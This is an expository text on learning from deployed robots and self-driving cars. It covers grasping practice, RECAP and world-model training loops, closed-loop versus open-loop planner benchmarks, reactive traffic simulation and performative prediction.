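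Random movements would almost never have lifted an object, so the first attempts came from a script that lowered the open gripper at a random spot, closed it and raised it again. The script worked 15% to 30% of the time. Once a learned policy succeeded in half of its attempts, the team used it to collect data, with some random actions mixed in. Like the Atari agents, the policy chose the action with the highest estimated value. Over four months, the log grew to 580,000 attempts.

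A policy trained on this log alone picked up unfamiliar objects in 87% of tests. The team then let the arms practise while training continued, and sent them an updated policy every ten minutes. After 28,000 more grasps, less than 5% of the log's size, the success rate was 96%. The test had 714 attempts, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the new grasps quickly corrected overestimated values, as the active Atari agent's own games did. Practice also contributed to the 87%, because earlier learned policies had recorded part of the log.

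### Better data or more data

The extra grasps made the log larger as well as more relevant, and the policy also trained for longer. Another result from the same paper helps separate these effects. A policy trained on only the first 320,000 attempts succeeded 78% of the time. The next 260,000 attempts therefore added nine percentage points, as much as the 28,000 grasps from practice.

If the failure rate had kept falling at the pace set by those two results, about 46% each time the log doubled, another 28,000 ordinary grasps would have reduced failures from 13% to about 12.5%. Reducing them to 4% would have taken a log of about 2.2 million grasps. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, but the amount of data alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

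A cleaner experiment would train four policies from the same starting weights, for the same number of steps:

| Policy | Added attempts | What chooses the actions in them |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | – |
| B | 28,000 | An older policy that no longer changes |
| C | 28,000 | The policy in training |
| D | 28,000 | Several policies, picked for variety |

The team would collect all the new attempts in the same weeks on the same robots, and the people judging the final tests would not know which policy they were watching. If B beats A, more data helped. If C beats B, having the current policy act also helped. If D does as well as C, the benefit may come from variety and not specifically from the policy's own mistakes.

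Variety in the data can matter a great deal. In a simulation, Kalashnikov and colleagues collected data with the script and with a half-trained policy, each of which succeeded about 30% of the time. Training on 300,000 steps from the script gave a success rate of 20%, the same number from the half-trained policy gave 37%, and 150,000 from each gave 86%. The script nearly always moved down at first and up later, so its data contained few other actions at each stage, which is a milder version of the balancing robot's problem.

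### Demonstrations, practice and corrections

A missed grasp costs a few seconds, and it is immediately obvious what went wrong. In a longer task such as making an espresso, an early mistake may cause trouble only much later. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a policy for such tasks. The policy, which has the same name as the paper, is a vision-language-action model: it turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The training method is called RECAP:

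1. The policy learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and robots, and then from demonstrations of one task.
2. Robots attempt that task. Some attempts run without help, while in others an expert watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network, the value function, trains on all the data for the task so far. It learns to estimate how many steps remain until success, with failed attempts treated as very long ones.
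4. A program uses these estimates to mark each recorded action as good or bad.
5. The policy trains on all the actions, with the mark as an extra input. When it is in use, the input always says "good".

The team can then repeat steps 2 to 5. Each round restarts training from the general version of both networks, which Amin and colleagues found helps prevent drift.

The marks depend on a quantity called the advantage. For actions in the new attempts, it is

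advantage = estimated steps remaining now − estimated steps remaining 50 steps later − 50

Suppose an espresso attempt has an estimated 1,000 steps left. If the estimate is 900 after 50 more steps, the advantage is 1,000 − 900 − 50 = 50, so the robot has made faster progress than expected. If the estimate has instead risen to 1,300, the advantage is −350. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a web post about the same work, gives the example of a robot that picks up the portafilter, the handled filter that holds the coffee, at a bad angle. The robot gets stuck only when it tries to insert the portafilter into the machine, but the mistake was the grasp. The value function can identify the bad grasp if attempts with similar grasps have tended to go badly.

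The researchers generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from new attempts counted as good. They lowered the share to 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, because the policy trained on demonstrations already succeeded at that task but was slow. Experts' corrections always counted as good. Bad actions stayed in the training data, so that the policy could learn from all the data without copying its mistakes.

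RECAP resembles training a model to imitate winners and has a similar weakness. Its value function learns how attempts turned out when people and earlier policies finished them. Suppose a quick way of folding a box flap saves time only if the next movement is precise, and earlier policies usually got that movement wrong. The value function will then rate the quick fold as bad, even if the new policy could complete it. Another round can correct this, but only if the policy still tries the quick fold occasionally. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an estimator designed for data from other policies could be better in principle, but they chose theirs because it was simple and reliable.

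### What practice changed

The company tested a two-armed robot on tasks involving laundry, espresso and boxes. Its main measure was throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour, which rewards both speed and reliability. The table compares each final policy with the version trained on task demonstrations but without practice.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Effect of practice |
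|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50% |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Throughput doubled by the second round |

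The final policies succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, except on the button-up shirts. For boxes, throughput fell after the first round of practice and then rose, so a single round can make a policy slower or less reliable. The company ran these tests itself, and human raters judged the results against several quality criteria.

The paper also reports long uninterrupted runs, including one in which the robot made espresso for 13 hours. The Physical Intelligence post gives the times as 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, which is 18 hours. Either would be impressive, but the length of a run doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

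The improvement depended on the training method as well as the data. Amin and colleagues used two established reinforcement learning methods to train policies on the same T-shirt and shorts data, and these policies improved little, if at all, on the version without practice. The company's own method also did worse without the robot's unaided attempts, but leaving them out also reduced the amount of training data. To separate the effect of practice from the effect of more data, the company would have to train a comparison policy with an equal number of new demonstrations, or of new attempts by an older policy.

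In a narrower experiment, the researchers laid a T-shirt flat in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. According to the main text, this involved no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear whether the robot's own attempts were enough to remove the mistake.

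Outside researchers have begun to test parts of the method, but neither of the two studies described here repeats the company's full procedure. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compares its own approach with an open-source reproduction of RECAP, because the company's code was not available when the paper was submitted. Both methods get the same amount of recovery data, but the comparison leaves out RECAP's repeated rounds of practice. The paper concludes that neither approach dominates. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which studies learning across 96 robots, uses an adapted RECAP as a baseline. Its version trains a separate value function for each task and starts from a policy that has never used the good and bad marks.

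### Updating the policy and the world model in turn

Physical practice is slow, so a team may prefer to train its policy inside a world model between rounds. The policy can then learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as happened with some policies in PlayWorld. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, use real attempts to find and correct these mistakes:

1. The team records roughly 50 successes and 50 failures for each task. Many of the failures are near-successes, in which the gripper is only slightly out of place.
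2. A video world model, already trained on 35,000 simulated recordings, learns from these attempts. It predicts both the video and whether the attempt succeeds.
3. The policy practises inside the world model, which generates groups of eight attempts. Training favours the actions from attempts that did better than the rest of their group.
4. The new policy acts on the real robot. Its successes and failures join the data, and both the world model and the policy train again.

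The real robot had two tasks, with 30 test attempts per policy on each. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of successes:

| Task | Before practice | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup on a plate | 4 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 8 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

Across both tasks, successes rose from 12 to 31 out of 60, too large an increase to plausibly be due to chance. The increase in the second round alone, from 23 to 31, could be due to chance.

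The cube task shows how the policy and the world model affect each other. The original policy pushed the cube imprecisely. After the first round, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube, because the first world model represented such movements inaccurately and rewarded them. The second world model learned from real attempts by this policy, which showed what the movement actually did. The policy trained inside the second model pushed the cube more accurately.

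Those failures would have been hard to record in advance, because the policy that produced them existed only after training inside the faulty world model. Each new policy may expose a different error, so a world model that was accurate enough for the last policy needs testing again.

Both rounds of policy training started from the same version, which had learned only from demonstrations, so the second policy did not benefit from practice in the first round. If its improvement was real, the updated world model is the likely cause. But the researchers did not test adding an equal number of new attempts by the original policy, so the world model may have improved partly because it had more data.

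Near-successes were especially useful. With them in the training data, the outcome in the generated video matched the real one in 90% of tests on real-robot recordings, compared with 54% without them. Leaving them out also made the training set smaller, but the drop was probably due mainly to the loss of the near-successes themselves.

The method is limited to short tasks for now. Liu and colleagues report that the generated video deteriorates badly after about 300 frames, which rules out tasks as long as making an espresso.

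### What a human takeover hides

If an expert takes over just before a robot drops a cup, the recording doesn't show how the cup would have fallen. A world model trained on such recordings lacks the examples of failure that would be most useful to its training.

Takeovers can also make bad actions look good. Suppose a robot grips a cup awkwardly 100 times and would drop it 80 times without help. An expert takes over in 70 of those 80 cases and saves the cup every time.

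| How the team counts the attempts | Successes | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued attempts count as successes | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| The team discards rescued attempts | 20 of 30 | 67% |
| Rescued attempts count as failures | 20 of 100 | 20% |

The robot's real success rate is 20%. Discarding the rescued attempts overestimates it, because the expert stepped in when things were going worst and the remaining attempts are the luckier ones. More data of the same kind would not fix this. Counting every takeover as a failure gives the right rate here, but only because the expert never interrupted an attempt that would have succeeded. If a nervous expert had done so, this method would underestimate the robot's success rate.

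RECAP's value function trains on all the data for a task, which can include complete attempts in which an expert stepped in. If such attempts usually end well, the value function may underestimate how dangerous the situation was before the expert took over. The attempts without help reduce this error because they show what the policy does on its own.

The team could also decide at random, before each attempt begins, whether an expert may intervene. The attempts in which intervention is not allowed would then give a fair estimate of how the robot performs alone. This is reasonable when the worst outcome is a badly folded shirt. If a mistake could injure someone, the expert has to intervene, and the team must learn the consequences some other way, for example with a dummy or in a physics simulator.

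Corrections also have practical limits. Amin and colleagues note that taking over from the robot disrupts the task and that even experts don't correct consistently. Corrections work well for large mistakes but do little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed. In the T-shirt and shorts task, the robot was becoming nearly as fast as the expert, so useful corrections were hard to give.

### The first release and the rarest mistakes

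A team can learn from a policy's attempts only if the policy is safe enough to release. The grasping project could start with a script that usually failed, because a missed grasp did no harm and limits on the arms' movement prevented collisions with their surroundings. A policy that handles hot coffee or works near people has to be much better before its first attempt.

RECAP starts from a policy that already does roughly the right thing. Amin and colleagues describe its exploration as largely greedy, with new behaviour coming only from the policy's randomness and from experts' corrections. This works well for making a known strategy faster and more reliable, but it is much less likely to find a different strategy that requires several unfamiliar actions in a row, just as random presses rarely open the combination lock.

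Rare mistakes may not appear in the data. If a robot spills boiling water once in 1,000 attempts, 414 attempts have only about a 34% chance of including a spill. A thousand robots making 414 attempts each would record about 400 spills, which is a strong argument for pooling data across a fleet. But the robots would have to spill the water to produce those recordings. If experts stepped in to prevent the spills, the data wouldn't show what happens after one.

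### Familiar settings and fleet data

Practice produces fewer failures as the policy improves. At a success rate of 90%, 600 attempts contain about 60 failures, and at 97% they contain about 18. Most of the new data then shows the robot doing what it already does well. *RePO-VLA* similarly points out that RECAP's ordinary attempts include relatively few severe failures. The RePO-VLA method deliberately creates bad situations, such as slips and displaced objects, and records people correcting them. This provides more examples of recovery, but the team has to think of the bad situations first.

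A robot's surroundings also limit what it records. Kalashnikov and colleagues replaced the objects in their bins every four hours during business hours, but the 28,000 grasps from practice were still less visually varied than the full log. To avoid overfitting to these grasps, the team gradually raised the grasps' share of the training data from 1% to 50% and kept using the old log. A robot that packs the same box in the same factory all year will collect even less varied data unless someone changes its surroundings.

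A fleet can help if its robots work in different places. Physical Intelligence reports that adding data from its partner Weave to the general training of an earlier policy reduced repeated missed grasps by 42% per load of laundry and human interventions by 50%. The version without Weave's data was trained on less data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from variety rather than quantity. To find out, the company could train one policy on 1,000 hours from a single laundry room and another on 50 hours from each of 20 rooms, then test both in a new room.

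## A self-driving car tested in recorded traffic

Few people would want an unproven self-driving car to practise among real drivers, so engineers first test its planner, the program that chooses the car's path and speed, in a simulator. The simulator is often built from recordings of real traffic.

Suppose that in one recording a human driver waits at a side road while another car passes on the main road at a steady 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The engineers replace the human with a new planner, which pulls out at 5 metres per second, 20 metres ahead of the other car, and speeds up by 2 metres per second every second. The recorded car drives on as if the lane were empty and hits the planner's car after about 2.8 seconds.

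A real driver would probably have braked. If the driver started braking after one second and slowed by 3 metres per second every second, the gap would never fall below about 4.6 metres. With a two-second delay it would shrink to 40 centimetres, and with a 2.5-second delay the cars would collide. The recording can't show which would have happened, because nobody pulled out. The driver's steady speed isn't evidence that they wouldn't have braked, since they had nothing to brake for.

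### Four tests of the same planner

The simplest test is open-loop. The planner sees each recorded scene and proposes a path for the next few seconds, and a program measures how far this path is from the one the human took. The planner never moves the car. If the human waited, a planner that proposes pulling out gets a poor score whether or not the merge would have been safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this penalty on valid alternatives among the reasons open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree.

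In log replay, the planner controls its own car while every other car follows its recorded path. The planner's actions therefore affect the positions it later has to plan from, but not the traffic around it.

In a third kind of test, the other cars follow simple rules, usually the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), in which each car adjusts its speed to the car ahead in its lane. The car on the main road therefore brakes for the merging car only once that car has entered its lane.

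The fourth test uses a model trained on recorded traffic to predict how each nearby driver will move next, given how all the cars, including the planner's, have just moved.

| Test | What the planner's car can influence |
|---|---|
| Open-loop comparison with the human | Nothing |
| Log replay | Its own position and what it sees next |
| Rule-based traffic (IDM) | The above, and the speed of cars behind it in the same lane |
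| Learned reactive traffic | The above, and the speed and path of nearby cars in any lane, as far as the model has learned such reactions |

NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, falls between the first two. It takes a four-second plan made from one recorded moment and checks it against the recorded traffic for collisions, road departures and progress. The planner never receives a view that results from its own plan.

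Replay can make a planner look more dangerous than it is, as in the merge, but it can also make one look safer. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the example of a lane change that narrowly cuts in front of another car. In replay, the other car keeps to its recorded path and nothing happens. A real driver might brake suddenly or swerve, causing a collision that doesn't occur in the replay.

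### Learned drivers in the nuPlan benchmark

In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of simulated traffic matters. They used nuPlan, a benchmark built on about 1,300 hours of expert human driving, and replaced its IDM cars with SMART, a learned traffic model they trained on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios. During a test, SMART predicts each car's next movement from the scene every half second.

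The study compared 13 planners. Two follow hand-written rules, four combine rules with learning, and six learned by imitating people. The last, CaRL, was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator with IDM traffic. Each test lasts 15 seconds and is scored from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort. A planner scores zero if it is at fault in a collision or leaves the drivable area. The table gives average scores on the main set of 1,090 scenarios for six of the planners and for the recorded human drive. The planners' replay scores come from earlier papers.

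| Driver | Replay | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| IDM used as a planner (rules) | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| Urban Driver (imitation) | 53 | 51 | 43 |
| Recorded human drive | 94 | 80 | 76 |

When SMART replaced IDM, 12 of the 13 planners lost points and one kept the same score. The average loss was about four points, and a little over five for the imitators. The ranking hardly changed. CaRL broke a three-way tie for first place, and two planners near the bottom swapped places. On this set, replay distorts the rankings more than IDM traffic does, although Hagedorn and colleagues write that IDM traffic distorts them. For example, PlanTF is nine points ahead of the simple IDM planner in replay but five points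 behind it in SMART traffic.

The human's score fell from 94 to 76 although the driving was identical in all three tests. The human had been responding to what other drivers did that day, and a recorded path can't adapt when simulated drivers do something else. A planner's score of 78 in SMART traffic therefore doesn't show that it drives better than a person.

IDM drivers are easy to exploit because they are passive. They leave large gaps, give way early, and brake hard if somebody merges anyway. A planner that forces its way into the lane can therefore merge quickly, while the simulated driver behind brakes to avoid a crash. The detailed scores fit this explanation. Scores for progress, comfort, time to collision and at-fault collisions worsened most under SMART, while scores for obeying speed limits and staying within road edges, which depend less on other drivers, stayed fairly steady.

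IDM can also make planners look worse than they are. Its cars don't respond to a vehicle in the next lane, so they react late when it changes lanes. Under SMART, scores fell less in lane changes and some turns than elsewhere, or even rose.

The researchers also ran 30 lane-change scenarios with extra cars added, ten at each of three traffic densities. Rankings changed much more in these scenarios. In the densest traffic, the score of a planner called DTPP fell from 73 with IDM cars to 24 with SMART cars, which moved it from second place to ninth. Two imitators fell from 61 to zero, and CaRL, which had trained among IDM cars, fell from 66 to 29. The simple IDM planner came first with 53. Hagedorn and colleagues explain that a safe lane change was often impossible in such traffic, and that rule-based planners tended to fail less severely, for example by staying in their lane. However, each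 average covers only ten scenarios, so a single scenario can move it by up to ten points. The added cars may also have created traffic unlike SMART's training data.

Over eight seconds, the paths of SMART's cars differ from the recorded ones by an average of 0.75 metres, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM. But this measures how well SMART reproduces what other drivers did after a human driver's choices, and the planner may make choices that no human made.

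The simulation also always uses the movement to which SMART assigns the highest probability. If 90% of drivers would brake for the merging car, the simulated driver may brake every time, and the test would never include a collision with one of the 10% who wouldn't. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest testing with less predictable drivers, which their software supports.

### When a better open-loop score means worse driving

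Wang and colleagues used published results to check how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop ones. For seven planners, they compared the distance from the human's path with the score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with reactive traffic. The rank correlation was −0.36. A perfect predictor would give −1, because a smaller distance should be better. UniAD, the planner closest to the human's path, had the second-worst driving score. Seven planners are too few to rule out a real relationship, but the measure is clearly unsafe for choosing between them.

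NAVSIM's score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. So an open-loop test can be informative if it measures collisions and progress instead of similarity to one person's driving. But with so few planners, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 0.98.

A high correlation across planners doesn't guarantee that each improvement in NAVSIM score is real. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested DiffusionDrive and its successor, DiffusionDriveV2, which was trained further to raise its open-loop reward. The successor scores higher on NAVSIM. But in eight-second closed-loop drives with replayed traffic, which doesn't react to the car, it scored 29.8, compared with 43.3 for the original and 91.1 for the human. With IDM traffic, which does react, the successor scored 31.9 and the original 45.3. Zhao and colleagues also found that the correlation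 between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell rapidly once a drive lasted longer than the four seconds covered by a plan.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, found a similar gap in ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, four leading models produced successful plans for 86% to 95% of turns. In three closed-loop simulators, the same models completed only 9% to 68%, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

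Only about a tenth of the failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles. More often the car left the road, hit something beside it, stalled or failed to take the turn. Rotating the car four degrees towards a model's weaker side at the entrance to the junction made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed. Gao and colleagues then took 71 failed turns and corrected each plan by the car's heading error, and the car completed 36 of them without incident. Corrections of the same size in a random direction rescued only three.

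This is mostly the compounding error that affects imitators in general. The known gap between open-loop and closed-loop driving therefore comes largely from the car's influence on its own position. The car's influence on other drivers is a further problem, and these experiments barely measure it.

### More data and better plans

More training data can improve open-loop scores long after it stops improving closed-loop driving. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained models on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. The error in their predicted paths kept falling up to the largest dataset. In a simulator, the distance they drove before leaving the road stopped improving at 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometre. The simulated highways had little traffic, so other drivers' reactions can't explain this result.

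Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, reports a more encouraging result in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). Closed-loop failures fell steadily, following a power law, as its researchers used more computing power for training. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, and point out that studies with the opposite result had compared different models rather than larger and smaller versions of one. That explanation doesn't fit the highway experiment, which also scaled up a single design. The relationship may depend on the model, the inputs and the driving task, so a team would have to check it for its own system.

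In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that their imitation model improved in closed-loop tests with more data, but levelled off after about 20,000 recorded scenes. When they removed other vehicles from the simulation at random, which should have made driving easier, the models drove worse. This suggests that the models had partly learned to use the surrounding cars as cues for their own movements. When a collision was near, the models also tended to register the dangerous vehicle too late.

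Human ratings can also improve open-loop tests. For Waymo's *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of rare and difficult situations, people rated three possible plans for each scene on a scale from 0 to 10. They took off two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A new plan gets its score from the rated plans it resembles.

Waymo compared these ratings with simulated outcomes. The simulator moved the car along each rated plan while the other road users reacted, then scored the result for collisions, progress and other measures. The highest-rated plan also scored best in the simulator 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the plan closest to the human's path. If each comparison involved the three rated plans, guessing would be right a third of the time.

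This is good evidence that people can recognise a sensible plan. But the car had to follow the plan whatever the others did, so the experiment doesn't test whether a planner can revise its decisions or recover from its own errors. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes the rating as an open-loop measure. The simulated outcomes also depend on the reactions built into the simulator, so ratings that match them might not match outcomes in real traffic.

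### The freezing robot

A planner can assume, as a replay test does, that nobody will react to it. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described how this assumption causes what they called the freezing robot problem. The robot predicts where each pedestrian will walk as if the robot were absent, then looks for a path that avoids all of them. In a dense crowd it finds none, so it stops or makes needless detours.

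Suppose four people walk abreast towards a robot that is 60 centimetres wide, with gaps of 40 centimetres between them. If the robot predicts that they will all walk straight on, every gap is too narrow. But two neighbours would each step aside by 20 centimetres, widening the gap between them to 80. Predicting more accurately how people walk when no robot is there wouldn't help, because even a perfect prediction would show 40-centimetre gaps. The robot needs to predict how people will respond to it.

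The merging car has the same problem in heavy traffic. If its planner assumes that every driver will keep their speed, it may wait for a gap that never comes. Replay does little to expose this fault, because in replay the assumption is correct. Of Wang and colleagues' eight planners, SafeDrive was the best at avoiding collisions on NAVSIM. It came third in the overall NAVSIM score but only fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises slow driving. They attribute the drop to excessive caution, and explain that planners that always avoid getting close to other vehicles can become deadlocked.

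### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman and Krause's answer was to predict the movements of the robot and the people together, so that each path can depend on the others. For the merging car, the difference is between these two probabilities:

Separate prediction: P(other driver brakes | scene so far)

Joint prediction: P(other driver brakes | scene so far, our car pulls out)

With the second, the planner can expect the driver behind to make room, and find a path that the first would rule out. Two of the planners in the nuPlan study take this approach. GameFormer models the strategic interaction between road users, and DTPP learns to predict traffic and to score its plans together while it searches a tree of possible manoeuvres. In SMART traffic, GameFormer scored 78 and DTPP 62 on the main set, well below the 89 of the rule-based PDM-Closed. Joint prediction is clearly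 not enough on its own, though the planners differ in too many other ways for this to show that it is harmful.

A deeper difficulty in learning the second probability from recordings is that human drivers don't pull out at random. They often wait for a sign that the other driver will let them in, such as a wave or a flash of the headlights. Suppose 100 cars approach a junction, and 50 of their drivers would brake for a merging car. A person who can usually read the signs pulls out in front of 40 of those 50, and in front of only two of the other 50. In the recorded merges, the driver behind brakes 40 times out of 42, or 95%. If a planner misses the signs and pulls out regardless, only 50% of drivers will brake.

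If it predicts 95%, it makes the same error as the model in the two-box game, because it lacked information the human had. Learned traffic can contain the same error, because SMART receives the map and the cars' movements but not waves or flashing headlights. A joint planner could then pass a test in such traffic because it and the simulated drivers are both too optimistic about who gives way. It is unclear how large this effect is in real driving data, since a driver who intends to make room often slows down first, and the recording includes that.

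Small random variations in the car's behaviour would help to measure its effect on other drivers, much as the probe helped with the balancing robot. The car should not merge at random, but it could randomly vary how long it pauses or how early it signals when all the options are safe. Other drivers' reactions to these variations would be free of this bias, though they would only cover cautious manoeuvres.

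### How people behave around automated cars

Testing a car in learned traffic also means assuming that people treat an automated car as they would a human driver. nuPlan's recordings show human drivers responding to other human drivers, so a model trained on them has no examples of how people respond to an automated car.

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews several studies that did measure a difference. In a field test with an automated Chevy Bolt, people felt more comfortable driving behind it than behind a human driver, and they kept a shorter headway (the time between one car and the next). Studies of recordings made by automated cars on public roads also found shorter headways. Some found that followers drove more smoothly and had more time before a possible collision, so shorter headways don't necessarily mean more dangerous driving.

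Even a modest change in how closely people follow an automated car could affect a test. If drivers stayed 1.5 seconds behind it instead of 2, the gap at 15 metres per second would shrink from 30 metres to 22.5. A simulator fitted to encounters between human drivers would then leave the car more room behind it than it would have on the road.

Several studies found effects in the same direction, so a real difference in following distance is plausible. The cause is less certain. Automated cars may brake more gently or predictably, and people might follow any such driver more closely. Or people may recognise the car and trust it, as one study in the review argues, so that their reactions depend more on their opinion of the technology than on how the car drives. The cause matters for simulation because a model could learn a reaction to smooth driving from human recordings that contain enough smooth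 drivers, but it could learn a reaction to the car's identity only from encounters with cars that people recognised as automated. An experiment could separate the two explanations by running the same planner in cars with visible and hidden sensors.

Such findings may not carry over from one place or fleet to another. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared Waymo's public recordings with independently collected data on automated cars in Phoenix. It examined how cars follow other vehicles, change lanes and set off from traffic lights, and in all three the behaviour in Phoenix fell outside the range in the Waymo dataset. The paper recommends checking the dataset against independent measurements before modelling behaviour with it.

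Headways are also only indirect evidence about the merge. A person who follows an automated car closely has already accepted it in the lane, whereas a driver on the main road has to decide whether to let it in. Some drivers might brake earlier because they don't trust the car, and others might keep going because they expect it to stop. The average reaction could then be the same as with human-driven cars, even though risky cases had become more common. A test of the merge would need to record how often, how soon and how hard drivers brake when automated and human-driven cars pull out into similar gaps.

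## Retraining when the world responds to the deployed model

A driver who brakes for a merging car is reacting to one car in one encounter, but drivers also adapt to a whole fleet over months. Once they learn to cut in front of a company's cautious cars, the company's next training set will contain many cut-ins. Retraining on that data changes how the cars drive, and the drivers adapt again.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a general theory of this loop. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a high interest rate, which makes the default more likely. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two hospital models. The first predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. Staff give those patients extra care, so fewer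 of them return and the model's warnings look mistaken. The second predicts death. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient with a poor prognosis, who then dies, making the prediction look accurate.

### The distribution map

The distribution map D takes a model's parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that the world produces while that model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues point out that D(θ) can be read as the result of an intervention that sets the model to θ. They assume that the map never changes, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution.

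A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example. Changing θ changes the data as well as the loss, as it did for the control engineers who alternated between identification and design.

A model can be the best in two senses. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it brings about, so retraining returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own deployment brings about. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that optimality is much harder to verify. A team can check stability using data from one deployment, but to check optimality it would have to know how every other model would perform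 on the data that its own deployment would produce.

### An invented example

Suppose a car has a single setting θ for its assertiveness. Other drivers yield to it by an amount z, which averages 1 + 0.25θ once they are used to the car. The loss is

θ²/2 − zθ

The first term penalizes assertive driving, and the second rewards it more when others yield more. For a fixed set of recordings, the loss is lowest when θ equals the average z. The team starts at θ = 0 and retrains on the latest recordings after each release. The table shows the first four releases, the point where retraining settles, and a setting that retraining never reaches.

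| Deployed θ | Average z | Actual loss | θ that looks best on these recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 1.3125 | −0.859 | 1.3125 |
| 1.3125 | 1.328 | −0.882 | 1.328 |
| 4/3 (stable) | 4/3 | −8/9 | 4/3 |
| 2 (optimal) | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

At θ = 4/3, the current setting has the lowest loss on the recordings. Drivers in the recordings yield by only 4/3, so the estimated loss for θ = 2 is −2/3. If the team deployed θ = 2, drivers would yield by 1.5 and the loss would be −1. Even if the team started at 2, retraining would lower the setting to 1.5 and then move it towards 4/3.

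More recordings from one release would only measure the average z at that setting more precisely. The team finds the slope of 0.25 by comparing releases. Drivers yielded by 1 at θ = 0 and by 1.25 at θ = 1, so if the response is a straight line, two releases are enough to calculate that θ = 2 is best. To make this comparison, the team has to keep the old recordings and know which version of the car produced each one.

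Once retraining has nearly settled, successive releases are too similar for this comparison to measure the slope accurately. Suppose z varies between encounters with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the team records 100 encounters per release. Comparing the first two releases gives the slope with a typical error of about 0.07. For the releases at 1.3125 and 1.328, the typical error is about 4.5, which is 18 times the slope. To measure the slope at that stage, the team would have to vary the setting deliberately, as the engineer did by adding a probe to the balancing robot.

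### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The number ε measures how strongly the model influences the data. If the parameters move by one unit, the points in the distribution would have to move by at most ε on average to match the new distribution. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. The model's influence must be small compared with the curvature of the loss. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the car, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so each round removes three-quarters of the remaining distance.

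With a slope of 1.5 instead of 0.25, the settings would grow without limit, from 0 to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on. Abrupt reactions can also prevent convergence. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. The retrained model then alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0, and no stable model exists.

The theorem assumes that each round of retraining finds the exact minimum of the loss on unlimited data. A second version allows for finite samples, but the number required grows with the dimension of the data. Both versions require a strongly convex loss, and the loss of a neural network generally isn't strongly convex.

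A stable model can still be far from optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show that its distance from the optimal model is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. If the car's setting must lie between 0 and 2, L is 2 and the bound is 1, while the actual distance is 2/3. The bound is reassuring only when the model's influence is weak. With a slope of 0.75, retraining would still converge, to θ = 4, but the performative risk would be −0.25θ² − θ. A more assertive setting would then always lower the loss, up to whatever maximum the team allowed.

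### Anticipating the response

A team that already knows the form of the reaction may not need to deploy a model. If the car's engineers knew the slope of 0.25 from another city, they could calculate the optimum of 2 using only recordings made at θ = 0.

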